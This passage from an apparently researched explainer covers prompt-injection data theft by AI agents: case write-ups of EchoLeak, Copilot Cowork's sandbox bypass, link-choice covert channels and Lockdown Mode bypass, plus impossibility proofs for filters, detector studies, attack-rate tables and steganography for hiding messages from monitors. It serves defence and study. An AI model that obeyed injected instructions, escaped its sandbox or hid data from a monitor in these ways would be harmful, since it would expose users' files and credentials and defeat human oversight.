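| Out | Messages | The agent puts data in an email, a chat message or a web form. |
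| Out | Tool arguments | The agent includes data in a request to a tool, such as the address of a page to fetch. |
| Out | Timing and size of traffic | An eavesdropper learns something about encrypted data from when it travels and how much of it there is. |

Researchers have shown several ways to get hidden instructions into real products. In October 2025, as Willison recounts, the security team at the browser company Brave tested Comet, an AI browser from Perplexity that lets users ask about a screenshot of a page. An image on the page contained text too faint for people to see. Comet treated the text as instructions, looked up the user's email address and tried to send it to an outside site. A month later, the security firm PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type in what looked like a programming guide. Google's coding tool Antigravity followed them and collected the user's cloud credentials.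 Antigravity's file-reading tools blocked access to the file that held the credentials, so the model read it with a general-purpose command.

An attacker may not need to hide the instructions. Brave's team also put instructions in plain view on a web page and had a user ask Fellou, another AI browser, to open it. Fellou then went to the user's email and sent the title of a recent message to an outside site. People use agents to avoid reading every page themselves, so they can miss visible text as easily as hidden text.

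The evidence on hidden instructions in sound comes from voice assistants. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) mentions earlier research in which attackers used ultrasound to give these assistants commands. None of the incidents below began that way.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the employee's email, files and chats and adding relevant passages to the model's prompt. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, found that an outsider could exploit this by emailing the employee instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it would retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send out confidential data. The employee did not have to click anything, so researchers call the attack zero-click.

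Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how his team got past four safeguards. Microsoft used a classifier to screen incoming material for prompt injection, but the team's email read like a request to a human colleague and never mentioned AI. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter did not recognise every way of writing one. The team had Copilot include an image instead of a link, so the user's browser requested the image automatically and sent the data contained in its address. The browser would load images only from a list of approved sites, but one of these hosted a Microsoft service that fetched content from other sites on request. Copilot normally cites its sources, so the email included an instruction not to cite it.

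Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, note that the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the company rated the flaw critical. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. The attack was a demonstration, and Reddy and Gujral found no report of anyone using it against a victim. The term "real-world" in their subtitle refers to the product.

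Copilot had leaked data in a similar way before. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw, discovered in February 2024, that let a phishing email make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, and within six months Aim Labs had an attack that needed no click. In December 2026, Fadilpašić reported three more methods, together called ReLeak, in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*.

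### Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork is an agent that can act throughout Microsoft 365 with its user's permissions. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described a demonstration that began with a skill, a file of instructions, often found online, that a user uploads to teach the agent a task. Five of this skill's 81 lines were malicious.

When the user asked for a review of the week's work, the agent collected links that anyone could use to download the user's files. It put these links in the addresses of images in a Teams message to the user. As soon as the user opened the message, Teams tried to load the images, which sent the links to the attacker's server.

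Cowork requires approval before it sends most messages, but it did not require approval for messages to the user. Displaying such a message in another application could still send data outside the company, so the exception is less safe than it seems. The malicious content also did not appear in the record of the agent's activity, so a user who checked the record would have found nothing wrong.

The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. When the researchers selected a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, instead of letting Cowork choose, the agent searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents. PromptArmor considered this a risk of the design, not a specific bug, and published it as a warning to users. One precaution it suggested was to block downloads from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. This has a major drawback, because people then can't print the files or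 open them in Word or Excel.

A second flaw gave an attacker much more control. Cowork runs code in a sandbox that is supposed to block network access, but a file-transfer service outside the sandbox would fetch files from any address that the sandboxed code gave it. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* explains how a script in a malicious skill could use this service to receive commands and send out the results. The script kept running even after the user pressed the stop button. This design broke Lampson's transitivity rule because the service was neither confined nor trustworthy. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated the flaw.

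### Anthropic's web-fetch tool

Anthropic designed Claude's tool for reading web pages to limit data theft. The tool could open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as those the user had typed or a web search had returned. An attacker therefore could not get Claude to write a secret into a new address and open it. Anthropic warned in its documentation that some risk remained.

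In July 2026, Willison (2026) reported that Ayush Paul had found a gap in the rules, which also let Claude open links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site that claimed to need the user's identity and offered Claude many links to choose from. None of the addresses contained anything secret, but the site's owner could see which ones Claude opened and in what order, and Paul used this to recover the user's name, home city and employer.

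In this incident, the agent leaked data through its choice of links, not in anything it wrote. A choice among 32 links can convey up to 5 bits, so twelve choices can convey up to 60 bits, enough for a name of about twelve letters. A filter that searched each address for confidential text would have found none. Of the incidents described here, this one most resembles the covert channels of the 1970s and 1980s.

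According to Willison, Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem, and it paid him no reward. To fix it, Anthropic stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages. Claude still chooses which search results to open, so a little information could in principle leak through those choices, but an outsider has far less control over which addresses appear in the results.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

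In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing requests to reduce the risk of data theft through prompt injection. The security company Check Point found a way around it. ChatGPT can preview a web page inside a conversation, in a sandbox that stops the page from contacting outside sites without the user's consent. Check Point found that the page could open a pop-up window that the sandbox didn't restrict.

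An attacker could have used a crafted prompt, a shared chat or a customised version of ChatGPT to bring in such a page, which could then send out the conversation. In the desktop application, the user did not have to click anything. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, some weeks before Check Point published its demonstration in November.

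The weakness was in ordinary application code, so a model that resisted every suspicious instruction would not have fixed it. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes another such flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension. The extension waited for a click before starting certain built-in tasks but did not check that the click came from a person. Another extension could fake the click and have Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. If the user had let Claude act without asking, Claude did this silently. Asking the user to approve an action therefore protects data only if software cannot fake the approval.

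### Open channels, poorly guarded

In most of these cases, attackers got data out through channels built for communication, namely images, links and file transfers. The defenders had usually tried to guard these channels but missed a way around their protections. The attackers did not need covert methods, such as varying the load on a processor or hiding a message in the wording of a letter.

Lists of approved destinations failed repeatedly. EchoLeak got past one through Microsoft's own service, and Willison has collected several other examples:

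- Salesforce's agent could load images from an approved domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it themselves and received customers' contact details in a test. Salesforce corrected the list and restricted the links its agent could produce.
- The email assistant Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts online forms. An attacker's form could therefore record the contents of dozens of private emails. Superhuman fixed the problem.
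- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact Anthropic's own servers. PromptArmor had it upload a user's files there to an account that the attacker controlled.
- Antigravity's default list included a public site on which anyone can record incoming requests.

In each case, the list allowed the destination but did not limit who could collect the data there. Approving a large service with many customers is poor protection, because an attacker can be a customer too. Many companies also approve web domains with much less scrutiny than Lampson's rule would require.

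The failure is not limited to a few vendors. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Atlassian had fixed a flaw in its Rovo assistant that let a single crafted link make the assistant send out company data. Willison considers the route for sending data out generally the easiest of the three conditions for theft to remove. Several of the fixes did this by limiting what an application would load or where a tool could go.

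Covert channels may matter more for agents than the known cases suggest. Researchers look for a working attack and have no reason to use a subtle channel while an obvious one works. Subtle leaks are also harder to discover, so they are less likely to appear in a collection of known cases. As vendors close the obvious channels, attackers may turn to subtler ones. In the web-fetch attack, once Claude could no longer write data into an address, Paul used its choice of links instead.

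### Evidence of real abuse

Hidden instructions have also appeared outside research. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These attackers did not need any data to leave. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for placing instructions in material that agents read.

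A large company has used the technique too. In early December 2026, a Chinese developer was managing cloud services with an AI agent and Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some of his queries began to return a long English text addressed to the agent, with a request for his login name, his email address, the location of his code, and the agent's task and instructions. His queries required none of this information.

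According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud described the text as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by an agent's frequent requests, and promised to stop returning countermeasures in the form of prompts. The technical evidence comes from one person's machine, and another user could not reproduce it, but the company's statement confirms that it returned the text. The explanation is incomplete, because the developer could also trigger the text with a single request that identified itself as coming from the official tool. He supplied none of the information it requested, and there is no evidence that any other agent did.

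In this case the instructions came from the supplier of a tool the user had chosen, so a rule that allowed all output from official tools would not have blocked them.

Data also leaks without any hidden instruction. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing unique web addresses and decoy credentials. Third parties visited the addresses and used the credentials, according to a summary of the findings, *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Dragos attributed this to break-ins at providers, unauthorised access to customers' prompts by companies that resell access to models, and poor handling of data. Hempel and colleagues' monitor would not have stopped these leaks, because it treats the connection to the model provider as internal.

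None of these reports documents an outsider stealing a victim's confidential data through a hidden instruction. This is only somewhat reassuring because, as Lampson observed, a leak generally leaves no sign. A victim of EchoLeak would have seen a broken image, and a victim of the Cowork attack would have seen an ordinary message.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper can learn something even from an AI service that sends data only to its user. Many services stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Encryption conceals the words but barely changes the size of each piece. Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café network, can record the size and timing of the pieces. McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tested whether size and timing could identify the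 topic of a conversation.

The researchers chose one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it. They put each version to 28 models 100 times, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They made small random changes to the spacing so that every query was unique and a provider could not reuse a stored answer. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from packet sizes and timing, and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

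On their measure, a perfect classifier scores 100 percent and guessing scores about 50 percent. The best classifier scored above 97 percent for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71 percent, for one of Amazon's models. Sizes usually revealed more than timing.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected how well an eavesdropper would do if there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. For 17 models, the eavesdropper could identify 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations with no false alarms. They rightly advise caution because this is an extrapolation. Their figures imply that each test included only about 2,300 unrelated questions. A classifier that wrongly flags one conversation in 3,000 would pass such a test without an error almost half the time. With 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target, it would raise about three false alarms per target. If it caught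 a fifth of the targets, only about one alarm in 18 would be correct.

An eavesdropper could improve on a rate of one correct alarm in 18 by watching the same person repeatedly, and the classifiers became more accurate with more training data. A government might also find that rate good enough for deciding whom to investigate.

Capacity is a poor guide to the harm here. If one conversation in 10,000 concerns the topic, a perfect answer to whether each conversation does so conveys only about 0.0015 bits on average, because the answer is almost always no. This would satisfy any of the old limits for covert channels. But someone whose question about a banned political movement is revealed to the police is harmed however low the average is. Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion fits this case better.

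McDonald and Bar Or tried three defences, and each helped only partly with the models hardest to protect. Adding random padding reduced the attack's score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent for one model. For another, sending tokens in groups of five reduced it from 98.2 to 94.8 percent, and injecting fake packets reduced it from 98.1 to 93.3 percent. Grouping worked much better for most other models they tested. Fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

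McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft deployed defences between August and October, while some other providers declined or did not reply. The main measurements all predate these defences and cover single questions to chat models. The researchers expect longer conversations to reveal more. An agent's traffic contains many more exchanges per task, including tool calls, but the experiment did not measure how much more these would reveal.

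## Can every hidden instruction be recognised?

EchoLeak and the attacks on Comet and Copilot Cowork would have failed if the model had recognised and ignored the attacker's instructions, or if a filter had caught them first. Developers are training models to disregard commands in outside material and adding filters that check the material before the model reads it. Attacks succeed much less often than they did a year ago, but there are reasons to doubt that anyone can reduce the rate to zero.

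### One sequence for instructions and data

A language model reads everything as one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of a web page each begin. Developers train the model to give the rules priority over the request, and the request priority over the page. The model learns this order from examples, much as it learns grammar. It therefore has a strong tendency to follow the order, but nothing in the software enforces it.

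Whether a sentence is an illegitimate command also depends on who wrote it and what the user wants. "Send the March invoice to accounts" is a task if the user types it, but may be an attack if a stranger emails it. If the user has asked the agent to deal with the day's email, the agent may be right to act on the same sentence from a colleague. An agent cannot ignore every instruction it reads either, because installation guides and forms consist largely of instructions that people want agents to follow.

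A filter that checks only the words lacks some of the information it needs to recognise a hidden instruction. The EchoLeak email, for example, looked like a request to a colleague.

### Pictures and sound

Images and sound make hidden instructions harder to recognise because a model can receive details that people don't perceive. A model processes a picture as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour, so it can register faint writing and slight changes of shade that a person misses. Microphones pick up ultrasound, which people cannot hear.

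Changes to a picture that are too small to see can still affect a model when there are many of them. Suppose a program scores a picture by multiplying each of a million brightness values by a weight and adding the results, and the weights have an average size of 0.01. Changing one value by one level out of 256 typically changes the score by about 0.01. Changing every value by one level, each in the direction that raises the score, raises it by 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000, but nobody would notice the difference in the picture. Vision models are far more complicated, but they also combine very large numbers of small contributions.

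*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary-looking images with no written command could steer openly available agents. A filter that only reads the words in a screenshot would find no command in these images. In 600 test cases, the model produced the attacker's text 84.5 percent of the time, and the intended change to the computer followed 20.3 percent of the time. These rates may not apply to closed models such as Claude, because the researchers tailored the images to each model using its internals, which outsiders cannot do with closed models.

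### What no filter can decide

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied filters meant to stop people from misusing a model. Their arguments are also relevant to filters that screen what an agent reads. Such a filter sorts text into permissible and impermissible. If it sorts by meaning, and the text may contain a program, it has to predict what the program will do.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out recognising every hidden instruction perfectly. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can determine correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

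Suppose a filter could always tell whether a program deletes the user's files. For any program, someone could write a new one that simulates the original to the end and then deletes the files. The new program would delete the files only if the original finishes, so the filter could tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this in every case.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle text of limited length. A perfect check is therefore possible in principle, though it could take impossibly long. The theorem also allows for a filter that blocks every program it cannot prove harmless. This would stop all harmful programs, but also many useful ones.

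The second argument holds for text of limited length. If a model can apply any reversible transformation to its output, such as encryption, and the reader may know how to reverse it when the filter does not, then any harmless-looking text could be a harmful text in disguise. A filter that has to block everything that might be harmful must therefore block all text, so the only consistent policies are to allow everything or nothing. The proof is valid, but its standard is severe because it treats any text that could be a disguise as if it were one. A filter can still be useful if some risk is acceptable.

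An attacker can also assemble something harmful from harmless parts. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each of its functions can be harmless on its own, so a user who knows how they fit together can request them in separate conversations, and a filter that judges one conversation at a time won't flag any of them.

The attack on Anthropic's web-fetch tool also relied on a sequence of individually harmless links. A filter could examine whole sequences, but its designer would need to know which combinations to look for.

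Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat filtering as a security problem and rely on measures such as access control and monitoring. A system could also allow only inputs and outputs from an approved list. This would prevent surprises but make a language model much less useful.

### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that limited computing power restricts what a filter can detect. A filter normally uses much less computation than the model it protects, so the model may be able to work out something in a prompt that the filter doesn't have time to.

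Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Rivest and colleagues introduced in 1996. These are messages that take little time to seal and a long time to open. The solver starts with a number x and squares it t times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by N, the product of two large primes p and q. The result, which unlocks the message, is

x^(2ᵗ) mod N.

Extra computers hardly help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The puzzle's creator knows p and q, so they can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, if p = 7, q = 11, x = 2 and t = 10, the solver squares ten times to get 16. The creator divides 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and immediately calculates 2⁴ = 16.

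Ball and colleagues construct a model that solves time-lock puzzles and obeys the instructions inside. They show that if there are many different innocent prompts, an attacker can make a prompt containing a puzzle look like one of them, and no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the two kinds apart. This assumes that time-lock puzzles take as long to solve as cryptographers believe.

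This result would not apply to a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the operator would have to make sure such a filter was safe, and could then use it in place of the untrusted model. This objection is weaker for prompt injection, because the operator of an agent usually trusts the model's aims and worries that it will treat data as commands. A second, equally powerful model that only looks for commands could help, although the same attack might work on both.

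They extend the result in several directions:

- If the model and the attacker share a secret key, no filter that runs in a feasible time can recognise the harmful prompts, even if it is more powerful than the model. A version with a public key gives the same result.
- For some models and some definitions of harm, no efficient filter can tell harmful answers from safe ones, even if it runs for longer than the model.
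- Filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them can fail too. If a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in text) can survive certain edits, a harmful prompt can survive a filter that makes the same edits.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model, but they prove only that for some models no adequate filter exists. They concede that their model's behaviour may be contrived. An ordinary model does not solve cryptographic puzzles unasked and obey what it finds. But they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as in 2016, when a thief stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed purely theoretical.

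Neither paper gives an error rate for ordinary web pages and emails. A proof that some input will defeat a filter does not show that attackers can easily find one, or that filters miss most of the attacks people actually try. Only experiments can show how often real attacks get through. Both papers deal mainly with users who want something harmful from the model. The model in Ball and colleagues' paper is designed to obey, whereas an injected instruction has to work on a model whose developer trained it to ignore such instructions.

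### A detector that recognised banners

Ball and colleagues' results cover filters that have no access to the model's internals. Another type of detector, called a probe, is a simple classifier trained on hidden states, the numbers the model computes as it reads. It learns to distinguish the hidden states produced by attacked pages from those produced by clean ones. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, built a probe with a near-perfect score, then showed why that score was misleading.

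They used 80 recorded web tasks and a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In one step of each task, they added a banner with a malicious instruction to the screenshot. They trained the probe on 48 tasks and tested it on 20 others. It achieved an AUC of 0.998, which means it had a 99.8% chance of scoring a random attacked step higher than a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%.

Li and colleagues then replaced the malicious banner with harmless ones in the same position and colour, and tested the same probe again.

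| Banner | AUC against clean pages | AUC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured box without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe could not distinguish the attack from gibberish, reacting just as strongly to both. It had mainly learned to detect a banner with writing on it. It was somewhat better at distinguishing the attack from harmless instructions, so it may have picked up part of the meaning, but Li and colleagues tested only five harmless texts. Many real web pages have cookie notices and advertisements, so a detector like this could raise false alarms on a large share of them.

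The probe did worse on instructions in a page's underlying text (0.705) and in the results of tool calls (0.771). A classifier given only four simple facts about each step scored 1.000 on both. One of those facts was how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. A real detector has no clean version to compare against, so this score is evidence of a flaw in the test, not of a usable defence.

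One small model and 20 test tasks are too few to show that probes fail in general. For the comparison with gibberish, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.327 to 0.647, so the probe may have had some ability that the test was too small to detect. Still, anyone who reports a near-perfect detector should also test it on harmless material that looks like an attack.

### Forged warnings on the screen

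A web page can display a box that looks like a warning from the operating system. The box is fully visible, but an agent working from a screenshot may mistake it for a genuine instruction. *MMA-SafetyBench* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often nine models fell for this kind of forgery.

Each of the 1,083 test cases added a forged alert, dialog box or stamp to an ordinary task involving a website, desktop computer, phone, document or video. The forgery was placed at a step where a false notice could affect what the agent did next. An attack succeeded if the model chose to click the forged button or, with documents and videos, produced the output the attacker wanted.

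The attacks succeeded 55.2 percent of the time on average. The rate was lowest on websites, at 43 percent, and highest with videos, at 69 percent. Without an attack, the models completed 84 percent of the tasks on average, so the tasks were not too hard for them.

The agents' standing instructions encouraged some of this obedience. For desktop tasks, they told the agent to "trust on-screen prompts as necessary system steps". Cui and colleagues therefore repeated the test with neutral instructions, under which on-screen notices did not take priority over the user's task. The average fell only to 50.6 percent.

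Another test kept the original instructions and added a rule to prioritise refusing malicious or illegal activity. This reduced the average failure rate to 19.5 percent, although one model still failed in 46.9 percent of desktop cases. A rule in the prompt helps, but it doesn't let the model check who created a notice.

The attack success rate can make a model look safe when it only clicks inaccurately. In one case, a model planned to click the forged button but chose a point outside it, so the attack was counted as a failure. Cui and colleagues also calculated a broader rate that includes every case in which the attack disrupted the task or the model adopted the attacker's goal. This raises Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate on desktop tasks from 42.6 to 79 percent.

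However, the researchers did not carry out the clicks, so they did not measure actual damage. They also used the same forgeries for every model, and an attacker who adapted them to one model might have done better. The best-known models in the test, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from 2025, and newer ones have done much better on other tests.

### Falling success rates

AI developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that accompany new models. Many of these figures come from Gray Swan, a security company that collects successful attacks and tests models against them.

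| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | – | 57.1% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | – | 5.5% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan | – | 2.0% in 15 |
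| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | – | 27.0% in 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | – | 8.5% in 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | 0.21% | – |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports attack success rates as high as 92 percent for competitors such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures. Attacks on that model never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, so the setting can matter as much as the model.

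The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), reports the Gray Swan result and also that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios with browser agents. This is impressive, but 129 scenarios are not many. If they were a random sample of attacks, a true success rate of up to 2.3 percent would still produce no successes at least one time in twenty. Attackers also look for whatever works rather than choosing attacks at random.

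OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes both internal and external tests. OpenAI uses GPT-Red, an AI system that searches for successful attacks, both to train its models and to evaluate them. A model is likely to do well against the kind of attacker it trained with. In the internal test of instructions in outside material, the model's resistance rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent of queries, so failures fell by a factor of about 18. In the more independent Gray Swan test, the failure rate fell by about two-thirds.

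In another test, OpenAI gave agents a browsing task with a simulated message board but no internet access. The board contained instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52 percent of trials. GPT-6 Astra interacted with the board in 27 percent of trials but never followed the instructions.

Google has also trained its models on automatically generated attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that this made attacks on Gemini succeed less often without significantly affecting its performance on normal tasks.

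The table shows clear progress between successive models on the same test, but comparisons between companies are less reliable because the attacks and safeguards may differ. The rates also depend heavily on who is attacking. In OpenAI's tests on the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers. A developer with only the human results would have thought the model far safer than it was. Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that attackers can defeat most published defences by adapting to them.

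Old tests also stop being informative. OpenAI has dropped two of its earlier prompt-injection evaluations because recent models score close to the maximum on them. A near-perfect score on a fixed set of attacks may mean the model is safe or the attacks are out of date.

### Many attempts

A low failure rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

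1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21 percent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 19 percent over 100 attempts, about 50 percent over 330, and 88 percent over 1,000.

Real attempts are not independent, as the results for Opus 4.5 show. At 4.7 percent per attempt, the formula predicts a success rate of 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for 100, but the measured rates were 33.6 and 63 percent. This is probably because almost every attack fails in some situations, while attacks succeed quickly in others. The formula therefore overstates the average risk from repeated attempts, but the risk is much higher than average for someone whose agent is in one of the vulnerable situations.

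Attackers can also target many agents at once, without knowing in advance which attempts will succeed. If 10,000 agents read a page containing an attack that works 0.21 percent of the time, it will succeed against 21 of them on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

Limiting the number of attempts against each user protects agents less than it protects passwords. An attacker can often buy the same product, test hundreds of attacks on a private account and send the victim only the one that worked best.

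False alarms limit how strict a detector can be. If one page in 100,000 contains an attack and a detector wrongly flags one clean page in 200, it will raise about 500 false alarms for every attack it could catch. A user who has to review them will probably start approving everything, and an agent that skips the flagged pages will miss a lot of legitimate material.

### Is the problem solvable?

In December 2025, David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, warned that nobody may ever fully fix prompt injection. OpenAI made a similar concession that month, according to The Decoder. In July 2026, The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved the problem for browsers.

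The falling success rates weaken the case for reading those statements to mean that training cannot achieve much. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 to 2.0 percent. GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor by a similar proportion. If this continues, these attacks may become less profitable for ordinary criminals than other crimes.

But David C was arguing about whether a complete fix exists, and a lower success rate does not settle that. The separation that prevents SQL injection works for every input, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The training of Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra makes the tested attacks succeed less often, but it gives no such guarantee, and the remaining failures are hard to predict. For models that read everything as one sequence, his view that a complete fix may never come is still better supported. Some designers therefore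 assume that an injection will occasionally succeed, and they limit what the agent can do afterwards.

Even perfect recognition would not stop every leak, because agents can also leak data by mistake when there is no attacker. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution, but the agent leaked data in 4.3 percent of cases. When it was given a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, it leaked data in 4.5 percent.

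## Can every hidden message in an agent's output be detected?

A monitor that reads everything an agent sends can easily catch a password written out in full, but it may miss one hidden in an ordinary-looking report. Hiding messages this way is called steganography, the ordinary content that might hold one is the cover, and testing content for hidden messages is steganalysis. No test can catch every hidden message, because a sender who knows exactly what ordinary output looks like can, in theory, match it perfectly. It is less clear whether AI agents have that knowledge.

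### The prisoners and the warden

In 1983, Simmons described the problem with a story about a prison. Two inmates, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but the warden reads every letter between them and will put both in solitary confinement if he finds a code. An encrypted letter would look suspicious, so they need to hide their messages in letters that look innocent. For an AI agent, Alice is the agent, Bob is whoever wants the data, and the warden is the monitor that checks what the agent sends out.

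A passive warden only reads the letters, while an active warden also changes them and can destroy a message without finding it. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) mention in *Provably Secure Steganography* that postal censors in the Second World War sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random in case they contained a message. Li and Craver (2011) proved in *A square-root law for active wardens* that when the prisoners share no secret key, the number of errors needed to ruin a message grows no faster than the square root of the cover's length. But changes can spoil honest letters. A passive warden avoids this, but he has to be able to tell which letters contain messages.

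### Measuring the difference

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the passive warden's task as a statistical test. The warden has a letter x and must decide whether it is ordinary or contains a message. Let P_C(x) be the probability that an ordinary letter reads x, and P_S(x) the probability that a letter with a message does. Cachin measured security by the relative entropy between the two:

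D = Σ P_C(x) log₂(P_C(x)/P_S(x)).

Relative entropy is the average evidence, in bits, that an ordinary letter gives that it has no hidden message. For example, suppose ordinary content is like tosses of a fair coin, and hidden messages make heads come up 60 percent of the time. Each toss has a relative entropy of about 0.029 bits. The warden learns almost nothing from one toss, but the evidence from independent tosses adds up, so 100 of them give about 2.9 bits.

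The warden can make two kinds of mistake. Let α be the share of ordinary letters he wrongly flags and β the share of hidden messages he misses. Analysing a letter cannot create evidence that the letter does not contain, so any test must satisfy

α log₂(α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α)/β) ≤ D.

If the warden never flags an innocent letter, this simplifies to β ≥ 2^(−D). At a relative entropy of 0.1 bits, he misses at least 93 percent of hidden messages. At 1 bit, he misses at least half. At 10 bits, the bound is only about one in a thousand, which no longer rules out a very good test, although the warden still has to find one.

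The relative entropy is zero only if the two kinds of letter have exactly the same probabilities. Then α = 1 − β, so the warden flags letters with hidden messages exactly as often as innocent ones, and reading them doesn't help him. More computing power or a better future test wouldn't change this. Cachin showed that secure schemes exist if the cover meets certain conditions.

To avoid detection, an agent that hides messages in its emails has to make the whole correspondence match ordinary correspondence. In *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, a talk on how much a sender can hide, Ker (2010) points out that anyone assessing a hiding scheme has to consider how one item depends on another. An agent's emails might each look ordinary while the full set contains a pattern that ordinary emails lack. A monitor can look for such patterns only if it keeps a log of the emails.

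### Wardens with limited computing power

Cachin's measure covers every possible warden, including one with unlimited time. Real monitors have to finish their work, and Hopper and colleagues proved a result about these. Under four assumptions, Alice can hide messages so well that no warden who runs in a feasible time does noticeably better than guessing:

- Alice and Bob share a secret key.
- Their letters are unpredictable enough. Whatever came before, no single continuation may have a probability of one half or more.
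- Alice can draw perfect samples of what an innocent sender would write next, as often as she likes and each independent of the others.
- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

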